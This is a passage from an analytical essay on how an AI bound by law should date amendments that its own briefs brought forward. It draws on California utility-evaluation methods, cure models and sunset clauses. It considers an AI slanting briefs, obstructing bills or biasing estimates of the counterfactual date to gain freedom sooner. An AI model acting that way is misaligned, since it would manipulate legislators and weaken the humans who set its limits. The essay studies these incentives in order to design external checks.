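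An AI therefore needs a good estimate of the date, although a charity can manage with a poor one. An AI that treats the payment amendment as delayed can't use the higher limit until the year the amendment would have passed without its influence. If the amendment passed in year 1 and the AI brought it forward by three years, the AI may use the higher limit from year 4. If the AI brought it forward by twenty years, it has to wait until year 21. During the 17 years in between, whether the AI asks for approval depends on its guess.

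### Thirteen countries

In 2024 LEEP published a new model covering its programmes in 13 countries. It estimated a cost of $4.49 per DALY-equivalent, with a 90% interval from $0.78 to $12.93. The team gave the inputs "intuitive" confidence intervals, based on its own sense of how uncertain each value was. In most of the countries enforcement had not yet begun, so LEEP had to forecast both when it would begin and when it would have begun without LEEP's help.

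LEEP's summary of the results doesn't include the number of years gained for any country. The assumption about years gained probably matters more than it did in the Malawi model, because LEEP now counts benefits until 2100, so a 20-year cutoff no longer limits how much of a long delay counts. The range reflects the uncertainty, but it still comes from people judging their own influence.

Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to lead paint in low and middle income countries* estimates that spreading lead paint bans through poorer countries twice as fast could protect 31 to 101 million children from exposure. This is useful to a funder choosing between causes, but it doesn't help an AI with one particular law, because the paper doesn't estimate a date for any single country's law. The average delay across ten places likewise did not reveal the delay in any of them.

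### Ballot initiatives and coal plants

Other evaluators have assumed shorter periods. One report on ballot initiatives assumed a "speed-up time of four years" for every initiative. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated that the Clean Air Task Force had brought regulation of US coal plants forward by 18 months, but called the estimate highly uncertain. It also estimated that an international plan to reduce emissions from deforestation came at least one year earlier, and most likely two, because of the Coalition for Rainforest Nations.

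Applying four years to every initiative ignores whether its supporters had another campaign ready or would have given up. The 18-month estimate is at least for a particular set of rules, which is the kind of estimate an AI needs. The difference matters because the AI may send the 20,000 in year 3 without asking if its briefs brought the payment amendment forward by 18 months, but must ask if they brought it forward by four years.

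### How California credits its utilities

California's utilities help to develop the energy standards for new buildings and appliances by doing research, writing proposals and working with the affected industries. The California Energy Commission decides what to adopt. A separate agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), sets the utilities' energy-saving targets. When the CPUC began to count savings from new standards towards those targets, it needed to know how much the utilities had contributed.

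CPUC's *Evaluators’ Protocols* (2006) sets out a method, and Lee, Haeri and colleagues, in *Utility Codes and Standards Programs*, describe how evaluators were applying it in 2008. The calculation has five parts:

1. *Gross savings.* Evaluators multiply the energy saved per building or appliance by the number that the standard covers.
2. *Compliance.* They subtract the savings lost because some builders and sellers ignore the standard. In one early field study, compliance ranged from 0% to 72% for building standards and from 37% to 100% for appliance standards.
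3. *The market.* They subtract the savings that would have occurred without a standard, because some customers would have bought efficient products anyway. Experts estimate how sales would have grown, usually along an S-shaped curve.
4. *Later adoption.* They stop counting on the date when the state would have adopted the standard without the utilities.
5. *The utilities' share.* They multiply the result by the percentage of the change that they attribute to the utilities.

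In symbols, the credited savings are

$$a\sum_{t=1}^{D}(G_t-C_t-M_t),$$

where $G_t$ is the gross saving in year $t$, $C_t$ is the part lost through non-compliance, $M_t$ is what the market would have saved anyway, $D$ is the number of years gained and $a$ is the utilities' share. Suppose a standard would save 100 units a year, of which non-compliance removes 30 and the market would have achieved 20. That leaves 50 a year. If the utilities brought the standard forward by six years and deserve 60% of the credit, they can claim 0.6 × 6 × 50 = 180 units. If they brought it forward by three years, they can claim only 90.

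Evaluators have calculated the utilities' share of the savings in several ways. A 2004 study credited the utilities with all the savings from any standard for which they had written a supporting report, and none from the others. A 2005 study listed five factors that lead to a standard's adoption, such as new test methods and work with outside stakeholders. It weighted each factor by importance and scored the utilities' contribution to it. The utilities' share ranged from 45% to 95% for appliance standards and from 32% to 85% for building standards. Under the 2006 protocol, evaluators should interview the people involved before and after adoption, check their accounts against documents and give more weight to those who know the process best.

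A party's percentage share of the credit for a law doesn't measure how many years earlier the law came because of that party. If a standard would have come six years later without the utilities, they made six years' difference, even if state officials were just as necessary. The percentage divides the credit so that everyone's claims don't add up to more than the total, as they did when the payment amendment needed both system A and system B. This is sensible for allocating rewards, but an AI can't use it to decide which limit to apply, because being 60% responsible for a four-year speed-up doesn't mean the AI brought the law forward by 2.4 years.

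### Who estimates the missing date

The protocol describes acceleration as a primary effect of the utilities' work. The Energy Commission updates its standards every three years, and the CPUC considered it reasonable to assume that without that work the state would have adopted the same standards much later.

To estimate when a standard would have been adopted without the programme, an evaluator assembles 10 to 20 experts, including Energy Commission staff and standards officials from other jurisdictions. The experts use the Delphi method, in which they answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, with the aim of reaching agreement. They estimate a separate date for each technology. Evaluators count no savings after that date or after 30 years, whichever comes first.

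Evaluators were slow to develop a method for estimating when the state would have adopted the standards without the utilities. In the 2005 study, which predated the protocol, a group of Energy Commission, utility and consultant staff estimated these dates along with everything else. They admitted that such judgments were hard to verify, since nobody could predict the commission's future staffing or "California's political will", and chose the shorter period when they disagreed. A 2007 study did not analyse the dates. Lee and colleagues thought in 2008 that the dates mattered little for the moment, because the state probably would not have adopted the standards so soon without the utilities. They planned to ask experts how likely that was, and to develop a way to estimate dates for future studies.

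Estimating the years gained is also easier for energy standards than for most laws. When standards are updated every three years, experts can ask which update would otherwise have included the standard. An amendment on payment limits has no such timetable.

### What has changed since 2008

The utilities can now claim more of the savings. For 2006 to 2008, evaluators initially estimated that new standards had saved 1,631 gigawatt-hours of electricity, of which they attributed 636 to the utilities. CPUC made a policy decision, outside the protocol, to let the utilities count only half of that, 318 gigawatt-hours, as a compromise between too much and too little credit. According to WRCOG (2025), a regional body of local governments, a later CPUC decision set separate targets for codes and standards and let all verified net savings count towards them. Savings that would have occurred naturally,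 or that came from other groups' advocacy, still don't count.

The programme has also grown. *What Was the Real Energy Impact of the 2008 Title 24 Energy Code?*, by Farah, Lee and Gruendling, describes utility studies in the 2010–12 evaluation that supported federal as well as state standards. ACEEE's *Utility Energy Code Programs and Their Potential Extension to Building Performance Standards* counts 14 states, plus Washington DC, that have ways to attribute savings from building codes to utilities, and five more considering or developing them.

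Evaluators have tried to keep utilities from judging their own influence. Utility staff helped set the scores in 2005, but the 2008 plan gave that job to the evaluation team and added industry members to the expert groups. CPUC's *Group B Notice of Intent to Award* (2018) proposed an outside contractor, Opinion Dynamics, to evaluate this work. An independent evaluator has less reason to favour the utilities, but still has to estimate a date that nobody can observe.

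The Northwest Energy Efficiency Alliance (NEEA) promotes stricter building codes in Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington. It assumes that it and its partners bring each new code forward by about ten years, rather than estimating a date for each code separately. It therefore reports savings for ten years after each new code. NEEA hired consultants to review how it assesses its influence. In *Independent Assessment of NEEA Approaches to Estimating Influence Over State Energy Codes*, Powell, Woundy and McGowan (2024) call California's method thorough and rigorous but advise NEEA not to adopt it, because suitable experts are hard to find and the evaluations could cost at least ten times what NEEA usually spends. They also doubt that the people involved could say what would have happened without NEEA, because so many groups work on each code together.

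### Are five years too few?

Freitas-Groff, who conducted the study of close referendums, thinks advocates greatly underestimate how many years of a policy they gain by passing it. Evaluators typically treat passing a policy as gaining about five more years of it, or as bringing it forward by about five years. He argues that this is too low by more than a factor of ten, and that the average policy probably stays in place for at least 100 extra years because it passed.

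Only about 40 of those extra years fall within the century his data cover. To reach 100, he has to assume that much of the gap between passed and failed policies continues into later centuries. But even 40 years is eight times the usual assumption.

One reader replied that the assumed period and the assumed yearly benefit are not independent. An evaluator who uses a longer period should often use a smaller average benefit for each year. A law may stop mattering when technology changes, or a weaker version may pass later and achieve part of the same result. Suppose a law prevents 100 units of harm in its first year, and its extra benefit then falls by a fifth every year. The total is

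$$\frac{100}{1-0.8}=500,$$

the same as five years at the full 100. An evaluator who multiplied 100 by five years would get the right total, even if the law would never have passed otherwise. The reader suggested modelling the decline directly instead of assuming a constant benefit that suddenly stops.

Freitas-Groff agreed that the two assumptions are linked, but didn't think this justified the usual figure. He could accept 50 to 100 years instead of, say, 150, but thought that 5 to 10 was still too short by an order of magnitude. He also suspected that many people who used 5 years thought it was too low but chose it to be cautious.

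The reply defends some cost-effectiveness calculations well, but it makes their numbers less useful to an AI. A five-year period may be shorthand for a benefit that fades over decades. If an AI read those five years as the delay for a law that would never have passed without its influence, it would start using the higher limit five years after enactment, even though the limit would still be 10,000 on the no-influence path. LEEP's eight-year figure also needs care. In an earlier version of the Malawi analysis, LEEP explained that the figure already accounted for what would have happened without its work, so it made no further adjustment. That one figure therefore covers every possibility, from another group testing the paint the following year to nobody ever testing it.

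### What an AI could borrow from evaluators

The most useful practice is to start collecting evidence before anyone knows the outcome. CPUC wants the first interviews held while the utilities are still choosing and testing technologies, and the last ones after adoption. Powell and colleagues advise NEEA to write a plan for each state before each round of code changes, so evaluators have specific signs of progress to check. They also warn that people asked several years later may not remember who persuaded whom. For the payment amendment, someone could ask committee staff in year 0 whether and when they expected a higher limit, and who else was working for one.

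California's practice of dating each technology separately would also work well here. A panel could give separate dates for payments of 20,000 and 40,000, which would allow for a weaker compromise on the limit. The AI should see the individual answers as well as the agreed date, because a consensus of eleven years would match nobody's view if half the panel expected a two-year delay and the other half expected twenty.

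Such panels are too expensive for every minor amendment an AI helps draft, but they make more sense for laws that give AI systems important new freedoms. Evaluators could also test a panel's accuracy by asking it to forecast when several legislatures that use no AI briefs will raise their payment limits, then comparing its forecasts with the actual dates. This would show whether the experts tend to expect laws too early or too late, though it would not verify the date for the AI's own amendment.

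Everyone who makes these estimates has some interest in the answer. A charity looks more effective, and a utility earns more credit, if the law would otherwise have come much later. The choice of evaluator might also matter. An evaluation for two of NEEA's funders recommended reducing the savings NEEA claims from building codes, while consultants NEEA hired found no evidence that it should. The consultants gave substantive reasons and left open a later adjustment, so the disagreement doesn't show that they were biased.

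The prospect of a penalty can also affect what people agree to measure. In *Transforming Market Transformation*, Higa and Yin recall that California's utilities began developing a broad set of metrics for their energy programmes, but proposed fewer when the regulator's staff asked for targets and could not rule out penalties for missing them. This is an insider's account, as Higa works for one of those utilities and one of the two helped lead the effort.

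When an amendment loosens an AI's limits, the AI has the opposite interest from a charity, because a shorter delay lets it use the new freedom sooner. The cautious estimate for the AI is therefore the longer one. When the Californian group disagreed in 2005, it chose the shorter period, which reduced the credit that utilities could claim. The same choice would let an AI use the 50,000 limit early. A lobby group that exaggerated how far its AI-written briefs had brought the amendment forward would make the AI wait too long.

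## Choosing a treatment when the later date is uncertain

Uncertainty about the later date matters only for amendments that loosen the law, because an AI that obeys both the law in force and the law as it would have been without AI influence follows a tightening amendment from its actual date. For a loosening amendment, such as a higher payment limit, the AI needs to know how likely legislators were to pass it without that influence and how long they would have taken. Nobody seems to have published the calculation below for laws, although statisticians and legal theorists use each part of it elsewhere.

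### A law that might never have passed

Let $p$ be the chance that legislators would ever have passed the amendment without AI influence. Let $m$ be the average wait if they would have, counted from the actual enactment. If the rate of passage is constant, the chance that the higher limit would be in force $t$ years after the actual enactment is

$$q(t)=p\left(1-e^{-t/m}\right),$$

assuming that nobody repeals it. With $m=4$, this chance reaches 63% after four years if $p=1$, but only 32% if $p=0.5$. An AI that knew only the four-year average would start using the higher limit at the same moment in both cases.

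Suppose the AI instead switches to the higher limit once it is more likely than not that the limit would have risen by then. If $p=0.8$, it switches after about 3.9 years, just before year 5. If $p=0.5$, it never switches, because $q$ approaches 50% without passing it. The AI then ends up treating the law as absent rather than delayed, although nobody chose that. A $p$ near 0.5 is realistic for a bill that depended on a close vote, since perhaps half of narrowly defeated measures never become law.

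The average delay doesn't help, because any chance that the law would never have passed ($p$ below 1), even 1%, makes it infinite. The median is finite if $p$ is above 0.5, so anyone who asks for the "expected" delay should say whether they mean the average or the median.

A constant rate is a convenient assumption. If a committee had already scheduled a vote for year 5, $q$ would stay near zero until then and then jump. If interest in the bill was fading, $q$ would rise quickly at first and level off sooner. An estimator can replace the formula with any curve that suits the particular bill, and the rules below still work.

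### Estimating the chance and the wait

Medical statisticians use the same kind of formula for diseases that some patients never get again. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the share of patients who have not yet relapsed as

$$S(t)=(1-p)+p\,S_u(t),$$

where $1-p$ is the share who never will and $S_u(t)$ is the share of the others who have not relapsed by time $t$. For bills, relapse corresponds to passage, and $S(t)$ is $1-q(t)$.

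The formula is hard to fit when researchers stop watching too early, because patients who will stay well look the same as patients who are only well so far. In one trial of leukaemia treatment, the curve was still falling after a year, with no sign of a group who would stay well. After seven years it had been flat for more than a year. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also describe a study that fitted such models to six cancer trials at two different times. The early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in a direction nobody could have predicted.

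One recommended check gives an idea of how long researchers would have to follow failed bills. They would divide the share of eventually successful cases that are still waiting by the share of all cases that are still waiting, and the result should be below 5%. With $m=4$ and a constant rate, that takes about 15 years if $p=0.5$ and 18 years if $p=0.8$. These figures are only illustrative, since *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time in cure models* (2026) notes that the check is not a formal test and was not built to calculate a minimum follow-up. Still, researchers would learn little about $p$ from following similar bills for three or four years.

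Estimating $p$ and $m$ may also require different evidence. *Explaining the incidence and timing of congressional responses* (2005) examines when Congress overrides the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. It found that features of the case mattered for whether Congress ever did so, while the political make-up of Congress and the Court mattered most for when. If payment limits follow the same pattern, the details of the bill help estimate $p$, and the balance of parties and the legislative calendar help estimate $m$. Strong support for a higher limit would not show that a vote was near.

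### Weighing the two errors

Switching at even odds makes sense only if both possible mistakes are equally bad. The AI can follow the looser rule too early, at a cost $E$, or follow the stricter rule too long, at a cost $L$. If it uses the higher limit, its expected cost is $(1-q)E$. If it keeps to the old one, its expected cost is $qL$. The higher limit is the better choice when

$$q>\theta=\frac{E}{E+L}.$$

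The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same threshold for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. In a civil case where the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Günther's *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (2026) ties the ratio to the severity of the punishment. On its illustrative scale, a wrongful 30-year sentence is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which puts the threshold at 10/11, or about 91%.

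With a constant rate, the AI should switch after

$$t^{*}=-m\ln\left(1-\frac{\theta}{p}\right)$$

years if $p$ is above $\theta$, and never otherwise. The table gives the wait for $m=4$.

| Chance the law would ever have passed | $\theta=0.25$ | $\theta=0.5$ | $\theta=0.75$ | $\theta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.5 years | 9.2 years |
| 0.8 | 1.5 years | 3.9 years | 11.1 years | Never |
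| 0.6 | 2.2 years | 7.2 years | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | Never | Never | Never |

In the payment example, $L$ is fairly easy to estimate. Asking for approval takes an employee's time and delays the supplier's money, which might cost 20 per payment. $E$ is harder to estimate. An early payment breaks no law, so the only harm is the AI's incentive to slant the next brief. Nobody has measured that, so the designers would have to choose a figure. If they choose 60, then $\theta=60/80=0.75$, and with $p=0.8$ the AI waits 11.1 years, until early in year 12.

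In year 3, two years after enactment, $q$ is only 31% if $p=0.8$. The AI should ask for approval unless an early error would do less than about 46% as much harm as a late one. That could be true of a benefits payment to someone who can't pay the rent. If the delay does the claimant 60 units of harm and the early error does 20, $\theta$ is 0.25 and the AI may pay without approval after a year and a half. Günther argues that the threshold in a criminal trial must always be above a half, because only a false conviction punishes someone who doesn't deserve it. That argument doesn't apply to the AI, because a person harmed by its excessive caution may not deserve it either.

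### Best estimate, cautious bound or fixed date

Courts usually deal with events that never happened by weighing chances, the method that came up in *Smithurst*. *McGregor on Damages* (McGregor, 2009) quotes Lord Diplock, who confined the more-likely-than-not rule to what did happen. According to the Canadian law blog ABlawg (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada drew a similar line in *Athey v. Leonati*, requiring only a "real and substantial possibility" that a hypothetical event would have occurred.

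A court that weighs chances can award 31% of a loss. An AI could imitate this with a sliding limit, which in year 3 would be 10,000 plus 31% of the extra 40,000, or about 22,600. It would then send the 20,000 on its own, even though the old limit would probably still apply. No legislator considered a limit of 22,600 either, and most rules don't contain a number that can be adjusted this way.

A better use of the courts' approach is to give the AI about as many years of freedom as it would have had on average. Suppose it operates until year 10, so nine years remain after enactment. With $T=9$, the average number of years under the higher limit on the no-influence path is

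$$p\left[T-m\left(1-e^{-T/m}\right)\right].$$

This is finite even though the average delay is not. The next table, again with $m=4$, compares it with what the AI gets if it acts on its best estimate ($q$ above 50%), acts on a cautious bound ($q$ above 90%), or follows the stricter law until five years after enactment.

| Years under the higher limit | $p=1$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
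| Average on the no-influence path | 5.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Best estimate | 6.2 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Cautious bound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter law for five years | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best estimate gives the AI a small reward for hastening laws that were likely to pass anyway, and a large penalty when $p$ is 0.5. The cautious bound amounts to treating the law as absent in all three columns, so the AI has the same reason to withhold help or obstruct the bill. The five-year rule comes closest overall, although I chose five years with these numbers in front of me. An organisation that expected $p$ to be 0.8 could match the average by choosing about 4.7 years, and one that expected 0.5 would choose about 6.3.

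Another advantage of a fixed date is that anyone can look it up, every copy of the AI can apply it, and no argument about the no-influence path can change it. But it treats a law the AI brought forward by a week the same as one that would never have passed. The AI loses nearly five years of freedom under the first law, and if it operates for decades, it still benefits from the second. Setting separate periods for routine bills and for bills with few other supporters would reduce both errors.

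### Uncertain law and uncertain history

Existing work on law-following AI deals with a different kind of uncertainty. *Law-Following AI*, a research agenda, asks how an AI should decide whether an action is legal when the law is unclear. It discusses two approaches without choosing between them. An AI that relies on its own legal reasoning might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them. Predicting what a court would say ties the AI to human authority, but some rules that bind the government are unlikely ever to come before a court.

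Neither method settles when legislators would otherwise have raised the payment limit. The law in force is clear, and no court will rule on that date. Kolt and colleagues list the level of assurance as a design decision, with probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees as the options. For a hastened law, designers could use a probabilistic specification for the date and a formal guarantee for the AI's behavior. They can't guarantee that an estimated date is right, but they may be able to guarantee that the AI asks for approval for payments above 10,000 until whatever date they have stored.

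Disagreement among estimators could show when an estimate of the later date is too weak to use. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures a rule's ambiguity by how much reasonable interpreters disagree about a case, and reduces that ambiguity by restricting the methods of interpretation or rewriting the rule. Designers could likewise ask several estimators for the later date, after agreeing on which records and methods count. If the answers still ranged from two years to never, the AI would keep to the old limit.

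An AI may not recognise that situation by itself. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) argues that current AI systems for legal decisions fail because they can't tell when the evidence is insufficient. It cites Michigan's automated unemployment system, which falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud. An AI that gives a confident date for every amendment would repeat this fault, so it must be able to answer "insufficient evidence".

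### Why the evidence gets worse

The chance $q$ rises each year, but only because time passes. Meanwhile, the evidence about the no-influence path deteriorates.

The early vote ends any rival attempts to raise the limit. Statisticians call this censoring, and the models that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe assume that censoring is independent of the outcome. That assumption is doubtful here because legislators may ask an AI for briefs mainly when they think a bill can win. The bills left for comparison would then be weaker, making the delay look too long.

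Copying pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose 10% of the remaining places would adopt the higher limit each year on their own, but 20% do so because they have seen it work where the AI helped. Treating these places as independent evidence gives an estimated average wait of about 5 years instead of 10. With $p=0.8$, the AI would switch after 4.9 years when it should have waited 9.8.

Later laws build on the amendment too. If legislators revise the payment rules three times, and each revision had an 80% chance of taking the same form on the no-influence path, the chance that all three did is $0.8^3$, or 51%. After a few decades, the legal code the AI followed would consist largely of its own guesses.

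The version legislators would have passed may also have been weaker. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a 50,000 limit and a 30% chance of a 30,000 limit, each with an average wait of four years. A payment of 20,000 then has $p=0.8$ and becomes available at even odds after 3.9 years, while a payment of 40,000 has $p=0.5$ and never becomes available at even odds. Once the higher limit has become normal, people may struggle to remember that anyone would have settled for 30,000.

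Waiting doesn't resolve these doubts. If $p=0.8$ and $m=4$, $q$ reaches 76% after 12 years and can't rise above 80%. Nearly all the remaining doubt is then about $p$, and the best evidence about $p$ dates from before the vote. This is another reason to record a forecast when the briefs go out.

### Who should set the date

Because the AI gains from a short delay, even a small bias in the estimate can benefit it greatly. With $m=4$, raising the estimate of $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 shortens the wait from forever to 7.2 years. If the AI operates for 30 years after enactment, it gains almost 23 years of the higher limit. By comparison, cutting $m$ from 4 to 3 when $p=0.8$ gains it only one year. The AI can supply records and arguments, but someone else should decide $p$.

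An outside panel like California's is the obvious choice to estimate the later date. Its members should give the chance that the limit would have risen by each year, rather than a single date, because dates can't be averaged if one member says "never". If two members expect a two-year delay and a third thinks the bill would never have passed, the average delay is infinite, but the average chance that the limit would have risen within two years is 67%.

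*Law-Following AI* suggests that randomly chosen panels of district judges from around the country be the first to hear disputes over how law-following AIs should read the law, because a single judge who could change how every such AI reads it would have enormous power. Random selection would suit a panel of experts estimating the later date too, since one expert's estimate could govern thousands of copies of an AI. It would also make it harder for the AI's owner to find a sympathetic expert, but it wouldn't help if all the experts asked the same AI model for a forecast.

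Panels will often have little evidence except how frequently similar bills pass. Legal theorists distrust such evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bus hits a woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. Most people think she shouldn't win a lawsuit against that company on the statistic alone. Panels must also choose a comparison group, since bills on payment limits may pass at a different rate from bills by the same sponsor.

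Critics of bare statistics object that they would be the same whatever the defendant did, so relying on them gives nobody a reason to behave lawfully. For discounting, this is partly an advantage. If the panel uses passage rates from before AI systems began writing briefs, the AI can't get a more favorable date by writing a more persuasive brief. These rates are crude, but they may protect legislators better than a detailed forecast that the AI could influence.

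### Letting the law expire

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. If the amendment expired in year 5, legislators would have to decide then whether they still wanted the higher limit. The AI could keep to the old limit until they renewed the amendment, and nobody would need to estimate the later date.

However, the sunset clause might itself bring the law forward. In *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, Fagan and Bilgel (2015) studied bills in the US Congress of 2007 to 2009 and estimated that a sunset clause raised a bill's chance of passing by 60% on average, and by about 20% for bills that already had one. In their sample of 1,025 bills, 13% of those with time limits passed, compared with 5% of permanent ones. Sponsors may add a clause because a bill is struggling, so Fagan and Bilgel used differences in how many children legislators had to help isolate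 the clause's effect. This works only if having children affects a bill's passage solely through the clause, which is hard to verify.

The experimental evidence is less clear. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read proposed laws with or without a sunset clause. The clauses didn't raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but didn't make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. The participants weren't legislators, who also bargain with each other, so the result doesn't refute Fagan and Bilgel. If sunset clauses do help bills to pass, an AI that recommends one adds to the influence that the clause is supposed to correct.

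Legislators must also treat renewal as a real decision, and the record on this varies.

- In Israel, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that most of the temporary laws he studied had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures always renew them.
- In Australia, AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would decide the future of special questioning and detention powers, and that the sunset clause and review would make little difference.
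- In the United States, Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, describes how Congress extended a surveillance power for four months in December 2023, then renewed it in the early hours of the morning after it expired.

The foreign and security laws in the last two cases attract far more attention than a payment limit would. Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) note that scholars have rarely studied sunset clauses seriously, so there is little evidence about routine laws.

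Even a careful renewal doesn't show what would have happened without the AI's influence. By year 5, companies will have organised their payments around the higher limit and will lobby to keep it, whereas without the AI they would never have had it. Expiry would also take the limit away from everyone to control one AI. Underhill and Ayres report that 12 American states gave up periodic sunset reviews of their agencies, partly because the reviews took too much time and money.

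### A fresh vote without AI help

Legislators could instead leave the amendment in force and vote separately on whether the AI may use it. Human staff would prepare the arguments, and legislators would know that AI briefs had helped to pass the original bill. If they approved, their vote would authorize the AI to start using the higher limit, regardless of when the amendment would have become law without the AI's influence. Other companies could keep using the higher limit whatever the result.

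Such a vote can't recreate what would have happened without the AI's influence. Members may still remember the AI's briefs, and the amendment is on their agenda only because of those briefs. It would also be hard to keep AI out of the preparation, because many legislative staff use it without saying so. The vote is valuable because it lets people who know about the AI's interest accept or refuse the amendment.

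The timing of the vote affects the AI's incentives. If members approve in year 3 and the limit would otherwise have risen in year 5, the AI gets the higher limit two years early. Holding the vote no earlier than the panel's date removes most of this reward. If the panel thinks the law would probably never have passed, the AI can use it only if members approve, and a long fixed wait before the vote would keep the reward small.

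The other difficulty is getting legislators to vote at all. A law with a sunset clause ends if they do nothing, so its supporters have to find time for a renewal vote. Here, if legislators do nothing, the only result is that one AI keeps asking for approvals, and few members will care. To get around this, a legislature could vote once a year on a list of the amendments the AI had hastened, and members could remove any item for separate debate.
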